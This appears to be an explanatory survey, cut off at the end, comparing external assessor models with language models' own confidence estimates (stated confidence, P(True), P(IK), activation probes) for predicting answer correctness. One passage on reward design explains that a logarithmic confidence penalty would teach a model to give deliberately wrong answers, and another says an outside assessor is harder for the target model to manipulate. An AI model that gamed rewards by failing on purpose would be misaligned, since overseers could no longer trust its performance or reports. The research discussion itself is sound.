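# External assessor models and a model's own self-assessment as predictors of its correctness

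## What is predicted, by whom, and how the predictions are judged

A large language model answers almost any question in the same fluent style, whether or not the answer is right. People who rely on its answers want to know, for each question, the chance that the answer is right. A system with an estimate of that chance can answer when it is high and abstain when it is low, either by declining to answer or by passing the question to a person or another system. Researchers disagree about whether the estimate should come from the model itself or from a separate predictor trained on that model's past successes and failures.

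The target model is the model whose correctness is being predicted. A correctness label records whether its answer to one question was right (1) or wrong (0). An assessor is a separate predictor trained on the target model's correctness labels. Self-assessment is any estimate of correctness that comes from the target model itself. The model may write out the estimate, or a researcher may compute it from the model's token probabilities (the probabilities it gives to each possible next word or piece of a word) or its activations (the numbers its layers produce while processing text).

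### One question, five predictors

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on about 10,000 questions of the form "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" Hungerford is a small town in England, and the models' accuracy on the full set ranged from 45.8% to 80.3%. At least five sources could estimate the chance that a model would answer such a question correctly.

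The simplest self-assessment is stated confidence, the probability of being right that a model writes out when asked. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this probability twice per question. Before answering, each model received only the question and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how likely it was to solve it, without attempting a solution. After answering, it received the question again with its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

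P(True) measures a model's confidence from its token probabilities instead of from a number it writes. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read off the probabilities the model gave to the two options. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, write the score as p(True) / (p(True) + p(False)). If "True" gets 0.72, "False" gets 0.08 and other tokens get the rest, P(True) is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9.

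The model estimates P(IK), short for "probability that I know", before it answers a question. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question, with some randomness in word choice, and counted how many were right. They added a small output unit to the model and trained the whole model to predict the share of right answers from the question. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was two thirds.

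An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong, and took w as the direction from the average for wrong answers to the average for correct ones. A new question with activations h gets the score (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score measures how far h lies from μ in the direction of the average for correct answers, and is not a probability.

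The assessor in the same study had no access to the target model's internals. An embedding model from OpenAI converted the text of each question into 3,072 numbers, and a standard classifier learned from the correctness labels to predict from those numbers whether the target model would answer correctly. For Hungerford, the assessor can use only the target model's record on questions that look similar.

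The boundary between external assessors and self-assessment is not sharp, because P(IK) and the probe also learn from correctness labels. An assessor differs from them in its input. In the narrow sense, which keeps the two approaches distinct, an assessor uses neither the target model's outputs nor its activations. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such predictors, defines assessors more broadly, allowing them to use the target model's activations on the question but not its outputs.

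### Who predicts, and what the predictor has seen

The predictors in this list differ in whether the estimate comes from the target model or from outside it, and in whether the predictor has seen only the question or also the answer. People comparing predictors often confuse these two differences.

| | Question alone | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Stated confidence before answering; P(IK); probe on the question | Stated confidence after answering; P(True); probe on the answer; self-consistency (agreement among several sampled answers) |
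| Outside predictor | Assessor | Verifier that reads the answer; surrogate scorer (a second model whose token probabilities judge the answer) |

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) express the second difference in symbols in *CALIBER*. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct, x the question, z the model's reasoning and ŷ its answer. Before the model answers, the quantity to estimate is P(c = 1 | x), the chance that it will answer this question correctly. Afterwards, it is P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), the chance that this particular answer is correct. If a model answers one question ten times and gets it right six times, the best possible estimate from the question alone is 0.6 for every attempt, which doesn't distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

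The difference remains when the model always gives the same answer, since a question-only predictor does not know what that answer is. A checker that reads "Hungary" in reply to the Hungerford question has strong evidence of a mistake, while the assessor sees only the word "Hungerford". If P(True) beats the assessor, that is little evidence of self-knowledge, because any competent outsider who read "Hungary" would also have caught the error. An assessor should be compared with P(IK), a probe on the question, and confidence stated in advance, while P(True) should be compared with an outside verifier.

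The usual measure of how well a predictor ranks answers is AUROC, the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Ni and colleagues trained small networks on the activations of Qwen3-8B, an open model. Adding the response to the question raised AUROC from 0.785 to 0.884 on mathematics and from 0.650 to 0.725 on factual questions. The networks with and without the response also had different training targets, so Ni and colleagues do not attribute the whole gain to the response. The gain is still large compared with the differences people debate. For example, on trivia questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, the assessor and the probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues scored 0.852 and 0.804.

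Stated confidence is less consistent: it usually predicts correctness better once the model has seen its own answer, but may sometimes predict it worse. In Kale's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on mathematics rose from 0.500 before answering, which is no better than guessing, to 0.791 afterwards. On logic puzzles its score fell from 0.767 to 0.695, though the margins of error overlap.

There is also some evidence that the two judgements use different signals inside a model. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares a probe that detects errors in a given answer with a probe for P(IK). The cosine similarity of their weights was 0.007, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 perpendicular ones. Probes with nearly perpendicular weights can still produce correlated scores, because the activations they read may vary together, but the result is evidence against treating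 an answer check as the same judgement as P(IK), only made later.

Predicting correctness before the model responds saves a lot of time. On problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, Ni and colleagues got an estimate from the question in about 42 milliseconds, while waiting for the response took about 185 seconds.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is how closely a predictor's confidence matches its accuracy. If a predictor is well calibrated, 90% of the answers it rates at 90% are correct. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size.

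A predictor can have a high AUROC and be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose it gives four answers the scores 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and only the first two answers are right. Its AUROC is 1 because both right answers outrank both wrong ones, but it is badly calibrated because its average score is 0.975 and only half the answers are right. Finlay and colleagues point out that a predictor that gives every question the model's average accuracy can look well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Such a predictor has an AUROC of 0.5.

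The first failure occurs in practice. Ni and colleagues measured P(True) on AIME 2025 for Qwen3-8B after further training on mathematics. The ranking was excellent, with an AUROC of 0.927, but the average P(True) was 0.981 while the model got only 34.7% of its answers right. Someone who accepted every answer scored above 0.9 would have accepted at least four in five, most of them wrong.

Bad calibration is usually easier to fix than bad ranking. A strictly order-preserving rescaling of the scores can improve calibration, but it leaves AUROC unchanged, so it does not help a predictor that ranks badly. Sometimes a crude rescaling is enough. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single adjustment largely fixed the calibration of answer probabilities from models trained on human feedback, across three evaluations. Choosing a rescaling requires correctness labels from questions similar to those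 the predictor will be used on. Many papers also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and label. It penalises both faults, so it does not show which of them is present.

### What happens when the system may abstain

In practice, a system usually uses a predictor's scores to decide whether to answer a question or abstain. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and error among accepted answers is the share of those answers that are wrong. The two should be reported together, because a system can bring its error close to zero by answering very few questions.

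In a hypothetical case, a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a predictor rejects 250 of its answers, 150 of which are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 700 | 50 | 750 |
| Rejected | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| All | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The system now answers 750 questions, 50 of them incorrectly. Coverage is 75%, and the error rate falls from 20% to 6.7%. Rejecting 250 answers at random would have left the error rate at about 20%, so the whole improvement comes from the predictor's ranking. The predictor also rejects 100 correct answers. With "accept" and "reject" as its only two scores, its AUROC is about 0.81.

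A stricter cut-off lowers the error rate but also reduces coverage, so the right cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Pacchiardi and colleagues plot this trade-off as an accuracy-rejection curve, then report the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping errors within a tolerance of 5%, 10% or 20%. The invented system meets the 10% tolerance at 75% coverage, but would have to reject more questions to meet the 5% tolerance.

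These figures describe the target model and the predictor as a pair. A model that failed every question would be perfectly predictable and of no use, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to rank pairs by prediction quality alone. A strong model with a mediocre predictor can also make fewer errors among its accepted answers than a weak model with a good one. (The word "coverage" has a second meaning in this literature. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, use it for formal guarantees about sets of answers or decisions to abstain.)

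### Access, and the three positions

The predictors someone can build depend on their access to the model. Black-box access provides only the text the model produces, logit access adds its token probabilities, and white-box access adds its activations and weights. Ou and colleagues count token probabilities as white-box, but logit access should be a separate category because P(True) needs two token probabilities, while a probe needs the activations.

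There are three competing positions on how to predict whether a language model is correct. The oldest in work on language models is to ask the model itself. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers to which a model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers overall, and that this gap grew with model size. The second position is that a model's activations carry more information about whether it will succeed than its words do. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two in open models and found that the best probes had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence, both before and after the model answered. The third position favors a separate assessor, partly because it is independent of the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a predictor that never reads the target model's answer is harder for that model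 to manipulate, and makes it possible to avoid running the model on questions it will predictably fail.

The deepest conflict is over whether a model has a private signal, meaning information about its own correctness that no outside observer of the question could recover. Kadavath and colleagues noted that their own method, P(IK), might only be learning how hard a question is in general, which an outsider could learn too. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that probes on a model's own activations had no general advantage over probes on another model's. When they looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, they found a modest advantage for factual questions and none for mathematics.

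A change of subject also affects the methods differently. An assessor may learn which topics a model tends to get wrong, then face topics missing from its training data. A probe may have detected something about knowledge in general, or only a quirk of its training questions. For self-assessment, the more serious worry is own-error dependence, a model's tendency to accept its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. If the same gap in a model's knowledge causes both a mistake and confidence in it, that confidence is misleading on the questions where users most need a warning. An assessor does not share that gap, but it can warn only about the kinds of failure it learned to recognise from its labels.

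The disagreement over when to estimate correctness is sharper for long reasoning and multi-step tasks. An estimate made at the start cannot account for a mistake the model makes halfway through, and one made at the end comes too late to save the time and money spent on a failed attempt.

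## The case for asking the model itself

When a model answers a question, its internal computation reflects how strongly it favoured that answer over the alternatives. If the question asks for a name, for example, the model may have strongly favoured one or found five almost equally likely. A record of the model's past results doesn't include this information, so an external assessor has to guess it from how the model did on similar questions.

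Asking the model also requires no graded answers, whereas an assessor needs them before it can make predictions and may need new ones when the target model changes. For example, someone who asks a model about last week's court ruling can ask how sure it is in the same conversation, even if nobody has graded its answers about court rulings.

P(True) and stated confidence have both advantages when they come from a model without special training. P(IK) and most attempts to improve stated confidence lack the second because they learn from correctness labels. So it matters a lot whether P(True) and stated confidence predict correctness well enough without that training.

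### P(True): asking whether an answer is right

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigned to its own answer. This works for multiple-choice questions, where each option is a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on a wide range of such questions. The measure works badly for free-form answers. A model that is certain about the first US president may divide its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and several longer phrasings, so each one gets a low probability.

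P(True) avoids the problem by turning a free answer into a choice between two options. The prompt lists "(A) True" and "(B) False" after the proposed answer and stops just before the model would give its answer letter. The model then assigns a score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. If t is the logit for True and f is the logit for False, P(True) is 1 / (1 + e^−(t − f)), which depends only on the gap t − f. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88.

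When asked this way without worked examples, the models gave scores close to 0.5 and were poorly calibrated. Adding twenty worked examples to the prompt improved calibration more than ranking. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and long mathematical solutions than for short answers. Larger models did better in almost all cases. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that the ability to check answers improves faster with size than the ability to produce them. If that continues to hold, self-assessment will become more useful as models improve.

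P(True) requires a second pass through the model, so it ought to beat measures that don't. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five small open models: Phi-2, TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. Phalod compared P(True) with answer likelihood, which adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each multiple-choice option and converts the totals into probabilities. Phalod used both the plain sum and a per-token average, which keeps long options from scoring lower just because of their length.

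On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's AUROC rose from 0.555 with averaged likelihood to 0.886 with P(True). On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, its AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. TinyLlama's fell from 0.562 to 0.363, well below chance, and the DeepSeek model's fell from 0.614 to 0.494. The plain sum was often the better choice there. Results also depended on the wording of the prompt. The smaller Qwen model scored 0.548 with one checking prompt and 0.620 with another, compared with 0.611 for averaged likelihood.

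A second look may help when the first answer was a slip, but it may fail when the model has learned a misconception, because the model will then accept the same falsehood again. Two benchmarks can't establish this, as Phalod acknowledges. The large gain on ARC-Challenge is also partly due to a weak competitor, whose score of 0.555 is barely better than guessing. All five models are far smaller than current frontier systems, but size alone did not make P(True) work well here, since the DeepSeek model was the largest of the five and one of the worst.

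### P(IK): training a model to predict its own success

P(True) requires an answer to evaluate. Kadavath and colleagues wanted to estimate from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They first considered having the model write a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains from giving the model examples, so they trained an added output unit instead. The unit produces a number at every token, but they used only the number at the end of the question for training.

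The important test was on unfamiliar tasks. The table shows the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks listed.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

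After training on trivia, the model could partly predict whether it would get arithmetic questions right, but it did poorly at this for story completion. Its calibration was worse than its ranking. On new tasks it mostly underestimated its chances of being correct, and for story completion it gave low scores to nearly everything. Larger models transferred better, but their predictions were still much better on tasks they had trained on than on new ones.

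The best evidence for P(IK) comes from adding information to the prompt. The model gave itself an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although training had used only questions without added context. Correct hints for mathematics problems also raised the estimate and irrelevant ones lowered it, while wrong hints partly misled the model. A predictor that had only learned which topics are hard would not be expected to respond to added information this way.

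Despite its name, P(IK) measures expected success, which is not quite the same as knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick at random and still be right about three times in four.

### Stated confidence, and how much it depends on the question

Users of commercial models often cannot see token probabilities and can almost never add an output unit, but they can always ask the model to state its confidence as a number. That number sometimes predicts correctness very well. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 99 trivia questions and give a confidence with each answer. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. Sampling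 three more answers and counting how many agreed with the first took more computation and did worse, at 0.765 and 0.790. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra samples, so those wrong answers received the highest possible agreement score.

These figures are rough because one model made only nine errors and the other eight. Meyer and colleagues also found that automatic grading had marked seven correct answers wrong across the two models. Grading errors like these may explain some reports of overconfidence, since a confident correct answer that is marked wrong gets counted as a confident mistake.

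In the same study, the researchers tested the effect of wording by keeping each answer fixed and asking for confidence in three equivalent ways, one of which asked for the probability that the answer was *incorrect*. Compared with the original request, the rewordings moved scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8. In a system that shows answers above 0.8 and sends the rest to a person, rewording the prompt could therefore change what happens to as many as one question in eleven. No wording was consistently best, as the more direct rewording improved DeepSeek's ranking and worsened Claude's. A cut-off chosen with one prompt needs to be checked again if the prompt changes.

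A more basic problem is that a model's stated confidence often barely varies. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large set of mathematics questions. Fewer than 5% of the responses came with a confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers also had high confidence. Rescaling cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one if both came with a confidence of 0.95, because both would get the same new value.

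Stated confidence can depend more on which model is answering than on whether the answer is correct. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models (Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o) three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each to its author's age and sex. Without any background information, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with a mean confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with a mean confidence of 88%. Within five of the six models, confidence had no positive relation to correctness. Lee used only three texts, chosen because the youngest author wrote the most formally, so the study shows that this failure can be severe, but not that it is common.

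### Asking about effort instead

Asking about confidence may be part of the problem. People judging their own work also consider how hard it was and whether they are good at that kind of task. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to language models by having the model rate seven things from 1 to 10 after each answer: effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to its goals, and confidence.

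One study tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight areas, from coding to moral judgement. The models were GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi 4 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, and two versions each of Qwen 3 30B and Qwen 3 4B. For most of them, the model's ratings of effort and ability usually predicted correctness better than its confidence did, with high effort pointing to a wrong answer. On the harder tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 6.7 AUROC points (out of 100) for the proprietary models and 8.9 for the open ones. Effort worked best for tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence worked best for recalling facts. Effort ratings were also less overoptimistic.

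The gain over confidence would probably be smaller in practice, because it was measured using whichever rating turned out best for each model, and someone deploying a model has to choose the rating beforehand. Averaging all seven ratings predicted correctness worse than confidence alone. Learned combinations did much better, adding 10.7 points for proprietary models on hard tasks and 16.9 for open ones, but they need correctness labels for training, which makes them close to an assessor that takes the model's self-reports as input.

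Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave open whether the ratings involve any self-monitoring. A model might rate a task as effortful because the question looks difficult. Such a rating would still be useful for prediction, but it would not be evidence that the model has special knowledge of its own answer.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, argued that prompting alone would not produce reliable confidence estimates. They asked open models from the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families for their confidence in open-ended answers to exam questions. More accurate models were no better calibrated, and even the best prompted model was much worse at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct than the weakest model trained to estimate this.

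The training was a form of P(True). The researchers showed a model a question and its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and adjusted a small set of added weights until the probability of "yes" matched the grades. They did this for LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. A thousand graded answers worked almost as well as 20,000. The trained confidence remained reliable on social science questions, though the training data contained almost none, and was lower for questions with no answer. A thousand labels is a modest requirement, but asking a model without this training requires none.

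It is less clear that the training taught self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with other, incorrect ones but kept the original grades, the trained model's predictions were significantly worse but still surprisingly good, so part of the skill came from recognising hard questions. After training, Mistral 7B was also better than LLaMA-2 7B at ranking LLaMA-2 7B's answers by how likely they were to be correct.

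Other researchers train the model's written confidence directly. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities q₀ to q₁₀₀ that the model gives to writing each confidence from 0% to 100%. The loss is the sum of qᵢ(y − i/100)² over all the values, where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It therefore penalises probability on high numbers when the answer is wrong and on low numbers when it is right. After training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the average calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B across five datasets fell from 0.277 to 0.108. Ministral-8B's error fell by a similar proportion, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 0.378 to 0.287.

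Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards, can train the answer and the confidence together. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for bad confidence. In their method, RLCR, a model that states confidence q receives

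reward = y − (q − y)².

A right answer at 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a 50% chance of being right, claiming 90% confidence earns 0.09 on average, while claiming 50% earns 0.25. When an answer has chance p of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by reporting confidence q = p, which earns p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

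A logarithmic penalty lacks this second property. If the model has a 50% chance of being correct and reports 50% confidence, it scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, so it would learn to fail on purpose. The squared penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some supporting paragraphs, so part of the task was to notice missing evidence. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a separate classifier, built from the same base model, that learned to predict the grade from each question and solution.

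| | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: AUROC | Six other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% without. RLCR's lead over the classifier on unfamiliar datasets is the best result here for self-assessment, because the classifier was trained on the same questions and transferred less well. But when the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the classifier reached 0.78 on mathematics and RLCR only 0.67. Adding a short round of imitation training first brought RLCR up to 0.78, but cut accuracy on other subjects from about 51% to 44%. The calibration error of 0.21 is also still large,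 and on unfamiliar questions the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

Later work found that RLCR does not stop confidence scores from bunching together. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with it, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on another, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns only from the confidence values it outputs, and the size of the update towards each value is proportional to how often the model outputs it. A model that almost never outputs 0.3 therefore has almost no chance to learn when 0.3 would be right.

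CalibSFT addresses this by teaching the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness label (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of responses to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target value. CalibSFT improved both calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, at similar accuracy.

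In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to write their confidence in mathematics and code effectively used fewer than ten distinct values. Their method, CREDO, instead reserves two tokens, H and L, and measures confidence as the probability of H divided by the combined probability of both. This is the P(True) calculation with new labels. Because the probability changes smoothly with the model's weights, training can correct it directly instead of waiting for the model to write a better number. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration in their comparison, but reading its confidence score requires access to token probabilities, while reading a written number does not. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number and trains on the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

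### Whether models act on their confidence

A model trained on human writing could imitate expressions of doubt with no internal signal behind them. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore adapted a test from animal psychology instead of asking models for their confidence. In the animal version, the subject can skip a trial when it is unsure. In Ackerman's delegation game, a model first sees a set of questions and how well a simulated teammate did on them. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass along the questions that it would itself get wrong, which Ackerman had identified with an earlier test.

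The 17 models, which dated from early 2024 to August 2025, included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 without its thinking mode, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B. They answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions on science and general knowledge. A model could do well just by passing on questions that look hard, so Ackerman controlled for topic, length, human ratings of difficulty and, where possible, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

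Many models still showed a significant link between what they knew and what they chose to answer, and it was generally stronger in newer models. But the link was weak, with a highest partial correlation with correctness of 0.3, or about 9% of the variation left after the controls. Few models showed a significant link on all four question sets. When the spread of the model's token probabilities was used in place of correctness, the highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5. This suggests that some models respond to an internal signal that is an imperfect guide to whether they are right.

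Some of the weakness may come from a tendency to pass too often or too rarely, rather than a lack of self-knowledge. In an interim report on the same project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed on too many questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on too few. Ackerman found some models reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and suspects that this reluctance explains GPT-5's poor result.

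The delegation game shows a correlation. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, went further by changing the models' confidence and observing the effect. They first measured confidence on 1,000 four-option factual questions, using token probabilities and, separately, the models' own statements. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, the earlier confidence predicted abstention in an analysis that controlled for question difficulty. Its effect was about ten times as large as those of the alternatives they tested: the question's topic, its type, and how closely it matched material retrieved from outside sources. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

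For the causal test, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence questions, all answered correctly, and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. Adding this difference to the activations on other questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. However, the researchers defined high confidence as a large lead of the best answer over the abstain option, so the difference may contain a general tendency to abstain as well as confidence. The earlier comparison does not have this problem, because the models had no option to abstain when their confidence was measured.

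Even a fully convincing causal result would show only that models use their confidence, which could still be wrong. In this study, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probabilities did, but in all four models it helped predict abstention beyond what token probabilities could explain. Kumaran and colleagues also examined the activations just before the answer and found a richer representation of confidence there. The stated number and the token probabilities both captured only part of it.

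## The case for reading the model's activations before it answers

A model's activations may indicate that its answer will be wrong even when its words do not. People who hold this view prefer to train a probe on the activations and use the probe's score rather than ask the model how sure it is.

A model's activations can predict its correctness much better than its stated confidence does. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked their six open models how likely they were to answer each trivia question correctly. This stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.502 and 0.643, while probes on the same models' activations scored between 0.734 and 0.826.

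Arithmetic offers a more direct test, because a probe can be trained to predict the right answer itself. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave the small open model Gemma 2 2B sums such as 652 + 185 and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. They trained some probes to predict the first digit the model would write and others to predict the first digit of the true sum. In the later layers, the best probes of both kinds were more than 90% accurate. The model got half of these sums wrong, so the activations must often have contained the right digit when the model was about to write a wrong one.

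Sun and colleagues checked whether the probe was doing the addition itself by training probes on layer 5, where probes could recover the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the sum did well only in much deeper layers, which suggests they weren't adding, since a probe that could add should have succeeded at layer 5. Sun and colleagues tentatively conclude that the activations hold partial and noisy information about the sum, which the probe cleans up and the model doesn't fully use. Most of their error detectors were over 90% accurate at predicting whether the model's digit would be right, compared with 50% for guessing.

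### Collecting the activations and labels

A language model splits its input into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, which every layer updates. A token's activation at a given layer is its list after that layer's update. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers, each list has 2,560 numbers.

Researchers usually take the activation at the last token of the prompt. A token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole question. The model also computes the first token of its answer from this activation. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model typically recalls a fact. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers build up information about Obama at the tokens of his name, the middle layers pass it to the last token, and the upper layers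 extract "Honolulu" from it. A probe at the last token may therefore detect whether the model has retrieved anything useful.

The labels come from running the model on questions with known answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next token, so each question produced one answer and one label. They avoided multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses would have counted as successes.

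The same researchers used 10,000 separate trivia questions to choose which layer to read. They tested every second layer in small models and every fourth in large ones, and kept the layer with the highest AUROC. Early layers predicted poorly, and the best layer was usually in the second half of the model. If someone instead tries many layers on the final test questions and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

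### Two ways to turn activations into a score

The simpler way is the difference-of-means probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used for questions like the Hungerford one. It scores a new activation h as (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where w is the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, μ is the midpoint between the two averages, and ‖w‖ is the length of w.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (2, 1) for right answers and (0, 1) for wrong ones. Then w = (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). A new activation of (1.5, 3) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 2). Multiplying that by w gives 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 1, and dividing by the length of w, which is 2, gives a score of 0.5. The score is positive, so the probe predicts a right answer. The 3 has no effect because the two averages have the same second number.

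Logistic regression, the usual alternative, produces a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h + b)), with the weights v and the constant b chosen to make the labels in the training data as probable as possible. Unlike the difference of means, it can account for how activations vary within each group. Suppose that in both groups, an activation whose second number is 2 above average usually has a first number about 2 above average too. The new activation has a first number of 1.5, and its second number is 2 above the average of 1. Subtracting the shared shift of 2 leaves a first number of about −0.5, which is closer to the wrong group's average of 0 than to the right group's 2. Logistic regression would learn to subtract the second number from the first, and would predict that the answer is wrong.

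*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared the two methods on true and false answers, using three models and three datasets. The difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.834, while logistic regression with a penalty on large weights averaged 0.952. A third method, which starts from the difference of means and corrects for activations that vary together, reached 0.920, so that correction accounts for most of the gap. These probes had access to a finished answer, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a probe can predict success from the question alone.

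The difference of means needs few labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 labelled questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the full training set of 48,540. They chose the method to test whether a single direction in the activations separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than to predict as well as possible, so their AUROCs may understate how much information about correctness the activations contain.

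### Predicting whether code will pass its tests

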